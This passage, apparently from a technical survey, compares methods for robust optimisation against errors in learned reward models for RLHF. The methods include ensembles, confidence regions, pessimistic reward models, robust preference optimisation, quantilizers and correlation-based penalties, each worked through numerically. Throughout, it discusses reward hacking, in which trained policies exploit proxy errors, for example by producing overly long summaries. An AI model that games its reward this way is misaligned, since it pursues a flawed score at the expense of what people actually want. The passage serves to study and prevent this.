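The minimum and the variance also require the models' scores to share a common level. Comparisons don't fix that level, and shifting one reward function by a constant can change which option has the best worst case, as in inverse reward design. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevent this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

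No such adjustment helps when the models share an error. Suppose A's true reward is 0.5 but the three models score it at 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9. The minimum is then 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, which still favours A. Subtracting any multiple of the variance also leaves A ahead, because the two sets of scores have the same variance.

How often this happens depends on how the models differ. For each of three model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to choose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to give too high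 a score to each other's top-ranked responses. Varying only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore gives a narrower uncertainty set than varying the pretraining seed as well.

Even ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Policies trained for summary quality became too wordy, and those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. If annotators favour long answers, every reward model that fits their choices will also score them higher, whatever its seed.

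Ensembles also use a lot of memory, because training must keep several large models loaded at once. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes a design that uses less, in which all members share one network and differ only in the final layer. The results on pretraining seeds suggest that such members will share more errors.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, use a shared network with five output heads. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the score. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal score $\hat R$, and the policy maximises

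$$\lambda\,J(\pi,\hat R)+(1-\lambda)\min_iJ(\pi,R_i),$$

along with the usual KL penalty. This uncertainty set has no radius, since it consists of the five heads. But expected reward is linear, so the objective equals the worst case over the blended rewards $\lambda\hat R+(1-\lambda)R_i$. The number $1-\lambda$ therefore acts as a budget: it determines how far the heads can pull the reward away from the nominal score. In the table above, if the first model is the nominal one and the agent applies the formula to each response, it picks A only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.85.

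Yan and colleagues suggest that underrating a good response does less harm than overrating a bad one, because most prompts have several good responses and the policy can learn another. They acknowledge that their method fails when all heads make the same mistake. Their training procedure makes this more likely, because they first fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and then train the heads to match targets calculated from its predictions. Each head sees a different fifth of the data, but the first model's errors affect the targets for all five.

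### A confidence region around one reward model

A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty set. Its last step is usually linear: the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$, called an embedding, and multiplies it by a list of weights $\phi$ to get the score. In a model such as LLaMA 7B, the embedding has 4,096 numbers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the embedding fixed and let the adversary change the weights. If $\hat\phi$ are the learned weights, the adversary may choose any $\phi$ with

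$$\sqrt{(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi)}\le b,\qquad M=\kappa I+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ adds up the embeddings of all responses in the preference data $D$, plus a small constant $\kappa$ on the diagonal. It is large in directions that occur often in the data, so the adversary can hardly change the weights there. The radius $b$ is the budget. For a single response, the lowest possible score is

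$$\hat\phi^\top e-b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}.$$

Suppose the embedding has two features, $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and $b=1$. A response with embedding $(1,0)$ loses $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, and one with embedding $(0,1)$ loses more, $1/\sqrt4=0.5$, because the second feature is rarer in the data.

Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), applies the penalty to the whole policy. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as the ones annotators preferred. The worst-case advantage over the reference responses is then

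$$\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

and the adversary reaches it with the weights

$$\phi=\hat\phi-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

As the policy changes, so do $g$ and these weights. Each update needs only this formula, so no separate adversary has to be trained.

Penalising the average embedding is less cautious than penalising each response, because the responses again share one budget instead of each having its own. Ignoring the reference responses, suppose a policy gives responses with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ equally often. Each response has a penalty of 0.51, but their average, $(1,0)$, has a penalty of only 0.1, because any error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalty on the average is never larger than the average of the separate penalties.

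In theory, the designer sets $b$ according to how confident they want to be that the region contains the true weights. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$ and looked for a value that stopped uncertainty from rising late in training and gave a high reward on validation prompts. When the radius is chosen this way, the probability that the region contains the true weights is unknown.

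The matrix can also make the region too small. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that with a linear last layer, the comparisons depend only on the difference between two embeddings. If both responses in every pair are equally long, the data contain no information about the weight on length. But $M$ adds up the individual embeddings, so length still counts as well covered, and the adversary can change its weight only slightly.

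More data shrinks the region further. With a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind, the penalty at a fixed $b$ falls to about a tenth. This reduction is appropriate for estimation error, but if annotators keep missing the same mistakes, the region shrinks around the wrong weights. In a test with a gold reward model, the estimated uncertainty did rise as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. However, the only label errors in that test were random ones that the experimenters had added to 30% of the pairs.

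### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. Their adversary may choose any reward function the network can represent, but it pays for fitting the comparisons badly. It solves

$$\min_R\Big\{\max_\pi\big[J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\big]+w\,L(R)\Big\},$$

where $L(R)$ is the usual training loss on the comparisons and the maximum is over policies that use best-of-$n$ sampling. The weight $w$ acts as an inverse budget: the smaller it is, the further the adversary can depart from the data.

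The method, called PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, best-of-$n$ sampling ($n=64$ in the main setting) selects the response to a prompt that scores highest under the current model. Training then lowers that response's score relative to a reference response while keeping $L(R)$ small. Lowering the score raises $L(R)$ only a little where there are few relevant comparisons, and more where people clearly preferred the response. PET doesn't need to train a policy at each step, because picking the highest-scoring response is already the best that best-of-$n$ sampling can do under the current scores.

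With a suitable $w$, best-of-$n$ sampling on the final reward model earns nearly as much true reward as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover well. The bound on the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but its constant includes $(1+e^{S})^2$, where scores lie between $-S$ and $S$. For $S=5$ this is about 22,000, so even with a million comparisons the bound at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible gap. The theorem also assumes that the annotators' choices follow the true reward through the Bradley-Terry formula, which rules out systematic annotator error.

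Xu and colleagues argue that a policy can maximise a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty, and theirs did well in a summarisation experiment without one. But their theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and pessimistic scores alone may not determine a robust policy. In the earlier $L_1$ example, an agent that maximises the rewards remaining after the adversary's cuts is indifferent between A and B. It might always take A, which guarantees less reward than the even split. A KL penalty breaks such ties because it leaves only one best policy.

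### A distribution over scores

An ensemble's scores for a response can also be read as samples from a probability distribution $p$ over its reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ at a price of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence. The response's effective reward is then

$$\tilde R=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

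The adversary's best $Q$ is proportional to $p(r)e^{-r/\tau}$, so it shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting it into the middle expression cancels the terms in $r$ and leaves the formula on the right. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the effective reward is $m-s^2/(2\tau)$.

A designer can instead fix a radius $\rho$ and allow any $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$. The previous result implies that, for every $\tau$,

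$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\ \ge\ m-\frac{s^2}{2\tau}-\tau\rho.$$

The right-hand side is highest at $\tau=s/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where it equals

$$m-s\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

The adversary can reach this value by lowering the Gaussian's mean by $s\sqrt{2\rho}$ and keeping its variance fixed, which uses a KL divergence of exactly $\rho$. A radius of 0.5 therefore lowers the score by one standard deviation, and a radius of 2 lowers it by two.

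Hahami and colleagues recover the three ensemble rules by varying $\tau$, and a fixed radius gives similar results. The table also includes the mean minus the standard deviation, a rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

| Rule | With a price $\tau$ | With a radius $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\tau\to\infty$ | $\rho=0$ |
| Minimum of $k$ scores | $\tau\to0$ | $\rho\ge\log k$ |
| Mean minus $c$ times the variance | Gaussian, $c=1/(2\tau)$ | – |
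| Mean minus the standard deviation | – | Gaussian, $\rho=0.5$ |

The Gaussian formula can be far too pessimistic when the adversary is strong. For the scores 1.0, 0.9 and −0.4, the exact effective reward at $\tau=1$ is 0.28 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.30. At $\tau=0.1$ the exact value is −0.29, but the formula gives −1.53, far below the lowest score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

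Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, so that $c$ needs no tuning. They acknowledge that $\tau$ and the KL weight serve different purposes and need not be equal. The KL weight reflects how far the policy may move, which doesn't measure how wrong the reward model is. A weight of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their reinforcement learning runs, would imply $c=50$. Coste and colleagues found that $c=0.5$ worked best in best-of-$n$ sampling, which has no KL weight.

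Any such rule works only if the spread of the scores indicates how wrong they are. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly assumes that the expected size of the proxy's error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement among models and among annotators. A mistake that all annotators miss produces neither kind of disagreement. In the example of a shared error, the scores for A and B both have a standard deviation of 0.04, so every radius lowers them equally and A stays ahead.

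### Errors in the comparisons themselves

The adversary can also change the preferences from which the reward is learned. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume that each observed preference probability may differ from the ideal one by at most $\varepsilon$. They use a form of direct preference optimisation, in which the policy's own probabilities imply a gap between the scores of two responses:

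$$u=\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the KL weight. If people prefer $y_1$ with probability $q$, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability, the expected loss on the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(u)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Since $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$, this loss falls by $u$ for each unit increase in $q$. The adversary raises the loss most by moving $q$ the full $\varepsilon$ against the policy's preference, which adds $\varepsilon|u|$. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with the gap between scores.

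Suppose people choose A over C 69% of the time and $\varepsilon=0.05$. If this were the only pair, training would fit a preference of 64%, and the reward gap would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.58. People choose A over B only 55% of the time, so the same budget reduces that gap to zero. Suppose also that A contains an error that annotators miss, and its true reward is only 0.5. Informed annotators would then choose A over B only 43% of the time. A budget of 0.125 is large enough to cover that mistake, but the gap is still zero, so the policy stops favouring A over B but doesn't learn to favour B.

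Distributionally robust direct preference optimisation takes the worst case over a fixed dataset. With a KL limit on the distribution of comparisons, for instance, the adversary can give more weight to the ones the policy fits badly. Suppose 80% of the comparisons have an average loss of 0.4 and the other 20% have an average loss of 1.0, so the ordinary loss is 0.52. A KL limit of 0.105 lets the adversary double the weight of the harder group to 40%, which raises the loss to 0.64. This can help a minority of prompts or annotators, but the adversary can't add a comparison that nobody made. If training makes the policy produce a new kind of response, the worst case may include no comparisons involving it.

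Li and colleagues instead take the worst case over pairs of responses that the current policy generates, and collect new preference labels for those pairs during training. The data then cover responses that the policy starts to produce as it changes, but the policy also affects which comparisons count. The two approaches can rank policies differently by how exposed they are to errors. The table compares two policies in the three-action example, with a uniform reference policy and $\tau=1$. The fixed dataset contains the pairs AB, AC and BC equally often.

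| Probabilities of A, B and C | KL from reference | Average $\lvert u\rvert$, fixed dataset | Average $\lvert u\rvert$, current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 27%, 1% | 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.48 |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1.04 | 3.5 | 0.10 |

On the fixed dataset, the policy that nearly always picks A has the larger penalty. When the pairs come from the policy itself, its penalty is the smaller one, because most of its pairs consist of A twice and have no gap. Li and colleagues' penalty therefore doesn't reliably keep a policy close to the reference.

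New labels reduce estimation error on the policy's current responses, but they come from the same annotators. If those annotators prefer long answers, the policy produces longer ones, and the next round compares long answers with each other. Li and colleagues give this kind of feedback loop as a reason for robustness. Because the pairs depend on the policy, the penalty is no longer convex, and their convergence theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring little improvement. The theorem applies to a simple class of policies with a finite set of responses.

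## Limits on reward error measured under a reference policy

If every annotator misses the same mistake, neither more data nor more reward models will reveal it. A designer may still have reason to trust the proxy on familiar behaviour, just as average speed can be a reasonable proxy while people drive normally. Several robust methods rely on this kind of trust. They limit the proxy's errors only on average, weighting each state-action pair by how often a reference policy visits it. The errors can be very large where the reference policy rarely goes, so the guarantee weakens as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

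### Quantilizers

The oldest of these methods is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A strategy that causes a crash scores well under the proxy, but people would hardly ever choose it.

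Let the reference policy be a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of $D$. With $q=0.1$, it draws from the top tenth of what people would do. With $q=1$, it copies $D$, and as $q$ approaches 0, it settles on the action with the highest proxy reward among those with positive probability under $D$.

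In the three-action example, the top half of the uniform reference policy, ranked by proxy reward, consists of all of A's 1/3 probability and half of B's. A quantilizer with $q=1/2$ doubles these amounts, so it takes A two thirds of the time, B one third of the time and C never. Its expected proxy reward is 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy.

Now suppose the proxy overrates each action by a hidden cost $c(a)\ge0$, so that the true reward is $\tilde R(a)-c(a)$. The designer doesn't know the costs, but assumes that they average at most $k$ under $D$. This $k$ is the budget. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Actions wholly inside the top fraction get exactly $D(a)/q$, the action on the boundary gets at most that, and the rest get nothing. Therefore $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action, and since no cost is negative,

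$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac kq.$$

With $q=1/2$, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most twice the reference policy's. If A's true reward is 0.5, the reference policy's hidden cost is $0.5/3\approx0.17$ and the quantilizer's is 0.33, exactly twice as much. The quantilizer still earns a true reward of 0.6, while the reference and greedy policies each earn 0.5. If A's true reward is 0, the quantilizer earns 0.27 and the reference policy earns 0.33, so the theorem's bound on cost does not guarantee an improvement over the reference policy.

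The designer doesn't have to guarantee that any particular action is acceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

Taylor also proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward among all policies whose expected cost stays within $k/q$ for every cost function that meets the budget. Suppose a policy takes some action $a$ with probability greater than $D(a)/q$. An adversary can choose a cost of $k/D(a)$ for that action and zero elsewhere, which averages $k$ under $D$ but gives the policy an expected cost above $k/q$. So the allowed policies are exactly those that keep every action's probability at or below $D(a)/q$. The best of these is the quantilizer, which fills the top-ranked action up to its cap, then the next one,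 and so on.

The same argument gives the worst-case value of any policy. The adversary puts the whole cost on the action that the policy favours most relative to $D$, which leaves

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\tilde R(a)-k\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}.$$

This is the $L_1$ penalty described earlier, with each error weighted by how often the reference policy takes the action. In the three-action example the weights are equal, so an average error of $k$ is a total error of $3k$, and the best policies are those already found for the $L_1$ budget. For example, the even split between A and B is a quantilizer with $q=2/3$.

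Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property. It chooses a given response with at most $n$ times the response's probability under the reference policy, because the response must first appear among the $n$ samples. The expected reward error therefore grows by a factor of at most $n$. This bound could be tolerable for $n=16$, but it is almost uninformative for $n=60{,}000$.

### When hidden rewards can be positive

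The bound depends on the assumption that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey (2019) analyses the case without this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Let $h(a)=R(a)-\tilde R(a)$ be the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out, and suppose its average under $D$ is at least $-k$. The best strategy depends on what else the designer knows about $h$.

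| Possible values of $h$ | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde R]-k/q$ |
| At most $c$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde R]-k/q-(1-q)c/q$ |
| At least $-c$ | Greedy policy or copying $D$ | $\max_a\tilde R(a)-c$ or $\mathbb{E}_D[\tilde R]-k$ |
| Anything | Copying $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_D[\tilde R]-k$ |

When $h$ can take any value, the adversary can make the loss of any policy not identical to $D$ grow without limit. It can make one action extremely good and another extremely bad, where the policy takes the first less often than $D$ does and the second more often. The two can still cancel out under $D$.

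When losses are limited but gains are not, the adversary can assign all the hidden gains to the low-ranked actions that a quantilizer drops, and a loss of $c$ to every other action. The quantilizer then loses as much as the greedy policy and has a lower proxy reward, so compromising between imitation and optimisation brings no benefit.

*When to use quantilization* argues that neither limit on $h$ is plausible for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have enormous benefits or harms far downstream, so only imitation has a guarantee. A narrower task might suit a quantilizer, but only if doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the person has put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations. The agent must also not reduce the frequency of rare, very large benefits that the proxy misses, and the proxy must rise steeply enough among fairly common actions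 to make leaving $D$ worthwhile.

The same essay warns against the common alternative of maximising a weighted sum of the proxy and a score for resembling the demonstrations. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action. If actions are continuous, any single action has probability zero under $D$, and its hidden cost can be unlimited. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the proxy, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

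### Quantilizing over many steps

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. If an agent uses $q=1/2$ for ten decisions, some sequences of actions become up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as under $D$. If each decision has its own hidden harm and these harms add up, the total still at most doubles. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of actions, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024.

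The agent could instead rank whole sequences and draw from the top half, which restores the factor of two but gains much less proxy reward. In ten repetitions of the three-action example, the top half of sequences averages a proxy reward of about 0.75 per decision, compared with 0.93 if the agent quantilizes each decision separately.

A middle course is possible when costs attach to state-action pairs. *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with the observation that quantilizing maximises a worst-case value, and that idea carries over directly to Markov decision processes. Let $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, and let the hidden costs average at most $k$ under it. The worst-case value is then

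$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-k\,\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

If the environment is small and its dynamics are known, a linear program finds the best policy. It maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R)-kt$ over occupancy measures and a number $t$, subject to $\mu_\pi\le t\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every state-action pair. The policy is generally stochastic, like a quantilizer, but it may not be equivalent to sampling from a top fraction of pairs. An agent can't spend time in a good state without passing through the states that lead to it, which rules out many distributions over pairs.

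### Correlation as a budget

A cap on average cost says nothing about whether the proxy is any good at telling better actions from worse ones. Laidlaw and colleagues assume instead that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the reference policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and checking that the proxy tracks what they want there. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

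$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0,$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the pairs that the reference policy visits.

A cap on the largest error would exclude many real proxies. For example, when automated cars block an on-ramp, the drivers behind them may wait indefinitely, so average speed can be wrong by any amount as a proxy. A correlation condition allows such errors as long as the reference policy rarely or never reaches those situations. Requiring $r$ to be positive also excludes reward functions that nobody would seriously propose, such as minus the true reward. An agent trained on that would do terribly, but it would be odd to call the result reward hacking.

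Laidlaw and colleagues call a correlated proxy hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose A's true reward in the three-action example is 0.40. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is still 0.58, but the proxy is hackable because the greedy policy earns 0.40 and the reference policy earns 0.47. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down once they optimised the proxy.

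Learned rewards can fit the definition too. If a reward model predicts well on fresh samples from the policy that produced its training data, and the labels are right, it should correlate with the true reward under that policy. Shared annotator errors lower the correlation but don't necessarily eliminate it. If the reference policy already gives fluent answers that contain mistakes, the true reward usually falls outside the set for a KL penalty. Under the correlation definition, such answers only make $r$ smaller, because correlation ignores the average level of both rewards.

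### The chi-squared penalty

A known correlation gives a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

The proof shifts and scales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, giving $z$ for the proxy and $t$ for the true reward. Because their correlation is $r$, $z=r\,t+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$, where $e$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $t$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of $e$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ must therefore come from $t$.

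The designer can't see the true reward but can maximise the right-hand side. Dropping the constants gives the objective of occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO):

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A lower correlation requires a stronger penalty. The reference policy has a bound of zero, so a designer who knows $r$ can always avoid reward hacking. If training raises the bound above zero, the true reward has risen. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a rise is hard to guarantee in advance.

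ORPO uses a chi-squared penalty instead of the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF, so the penalty rises much faster when the policy favours responses the reference policy rarely gives. In the earlier example, where the reward model scored C at 1.7 instead of 0.2, the policy trained with a KL penalty took C 94% of the time and earned a true reward of 0.24. The correlation between proxy and true reward in that example is 0.26. Given this correlation, ORPO's best policy takes A about 93% of the time and C about 7%, and earns 0.94, slightly more than the reference policy's 0.91. A heavier KL penalty would also have limited the damage, but there is no comparable rule for setting its weight.

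ORPO also penalises changes in the occupancy measure, whereas RLHF penalises changes in action probabilities. In a diabetes simulator where the proxy favours cheap treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single prompts, but not for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

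### The exact worst case

ORPO's bound holds for every true reward with the assumed correlation, but it is looser than necessary. It is exact only if $e$ lines up perfectly with the change in policy. The true reward would then not change, because $t$ is uncorrelated with $e$, so the bound can be exact only when it equals zero.

Liu and colleagues, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the true minimum. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. The mean and standard deviation only shift and stretch the worst-case value, so they don't affect which policy is best. Setting them to 0 and 1 gives

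$$\mathcal{R}_r=\big\{R:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[R]=0,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[R^2]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[R\,z]=r\big\},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average over pairs that the reference policy visits and $z$ is again the normalised proxy. A policy's expected reward under a function in this set is its improvement over the reference, in standard deviations of the true reward.

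The adversary wants to minimise an average over the trained policy's visits, but its constraints are averages over the reference policy's visits. A change of measure puts both on the same footing. Let $\rho(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$. Then

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\rho R].$$

The adversary now minimises $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\rho R]$ under three constraints. Attaching a multiplier to each one and setting the derivative with respect to $R(s,a)$ to zero gives

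$$R^*=\frac{\rho-\lambda_1 z-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_3}.$$

The constraints determine the multipliers. Let $G=J(\pi,z)$ be the policy's gain in normalised proxy reward, and let $\chi^2$ be the divergence between the two occupancy measures.

- Since $\rho$ averages 1 and $z$ averages 0, a mean of zero requires $\lambda_2=1$.
- The average of $\rho z$ is $G$, so a correlation of $r$ requires $\lambda_1=G-2r\lambda_3$.
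- Substituting both gives $R^*=r z+(\rho-1-Gz)/(2\lambda_3)$. The second term is uncorrelated with $z$ and its numerator has variance $\chi^2-G^2$, so a variance of 1 requires $4\lambda_3^2=(\chi^2-G^2)/(1-r^2)$.

The negative root for $\lambda_3$ gives the minimum and the positive root the maximum. Fixing the variance makes the set non-convex, and in general a point where the derivative vanishes need not be the global minimum. Here it is, because the adversary is minimising a linear function over a sphere, which has no other stationary points. The adversary's reward is therefore

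$$R^*=r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\rho-1-Gz}{\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}}.$$

It keeps as much of the proxy as the correlation requires and uses the rest of its freedom against whatever the policy does more often than the proxy alone would explain. The average of $R^*$ under the policy is the new objective:

$$\max_\pi\ r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

Their Theorem 1 follows at once. If the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and lies in $\mathcal{R}_r$, its expected value can't be below the minimum over the set, so

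$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\ \ge\ r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

For a policy that raises the proxy, the right-hand side increases with $r$, so the guarantee also holds if the real correlation is higher than the designer assumed.

The three-action example is small enough to show the entire set. With $r=0.6$, only two reward functions satisfy all three constraints.

| | A | B | C |
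|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised proxy $z$ | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| First reward function | −0.23 | 1.32 | −1.10 |
| Second reward function | 1.40 | −0.85 | −0.55 |

If the agent always takes A, the adversary picks the first function, and the agent ends up 0.23 standard deviations below the reference policy. If the agent splits evenly between A and B, the adversary picks the second function, but the agent still ends up 0.28 standard deviations above the reference policy. The next table compares the exact worst case with ORPO's bound.

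| A, B and C | Proxy gain $G$ | $\chi^2$ | ORPO's bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.98 | 2.00 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 67%, 33%, 0% (quantilizer, $q=1/2$) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 57%, 43%, 0% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The policy in the last row is the max-min choice in this example for any positive $r$ up to about 0.97, above which the agent should always take A. It changes each action's probability in proportion to $z$, so $\chi^2=G^2$ and the penalty disappears. Its gain is $0.73r$ under every reward function with correlation $r$. ORPO's best policy at $r=0.6$ is nearly the same, taking A 59% of the time.

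Subtracting $G^2$ keeps the penalty from applying to changes that merely follow the proxy, since $r$ already measures the proxy's reliability. The two objectives also weight the penalty differently when the proxy is weak. Dividing the exact objective by $r$ gives a penalty weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, while ORPO's weight in the same units is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r=0.1$, the exact objective's weight is about 10 and ORPO's is about 1.

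### Correlation between prompts

The adversary has a single budget for all states, so correlation in some states can make up for a lack of it in others. This is a problem in RLHF. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to an easy question highly and every answer to a hard question poorly, and the true reward is similar. The overall correlation may be strong even if the reward model can't tell good answers to a question from bad ones. Training can't change which questions the policy receives, so this correlation doesn't help the policy.

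Let $v$ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The policy can only shift probability among those responses, so neither ORPO's bound nor the exact worst case can exceed zero unless $v>1-r^2$. With $r=0.6$, more than 64% of the variance must lie within prompts; otherwise the safest policy is the reference policy.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores differ from one prompt to another, so a correlation $r$ measured across prompts is partly arbitrary. A designer can avoid this problem by subtracting from each reward its average for that prompt under the reference policy before measuring $r$. The subtraction doesn't change any policy's improvement over the reference.

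### Rewards built from known features

The set $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains many reward functions that make no sense to a person. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider rewards of the form $R(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists known features and the adversary chooses nonnegative weights $\theta$. The constraints on mean, variance and correlation stay the same. In the traffic simulator, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

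Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights, can rule out the reward function the adversary would choose. Suppose the features in the three-action example are fluency and accuracy. A has fluency 1 and accuracy 0, B has 0.5 and 1, and C has 0 for both. Up to a constant, the first reward function in the set is 0.87 times fluency plus 1.98 times accuracy. The second is excluded because it would need a weight of about −1.28 on accuracy. If the designer is right about the features, only the first function remains, and always taking B guarantees a gain of 1.32 instead of 0.44.

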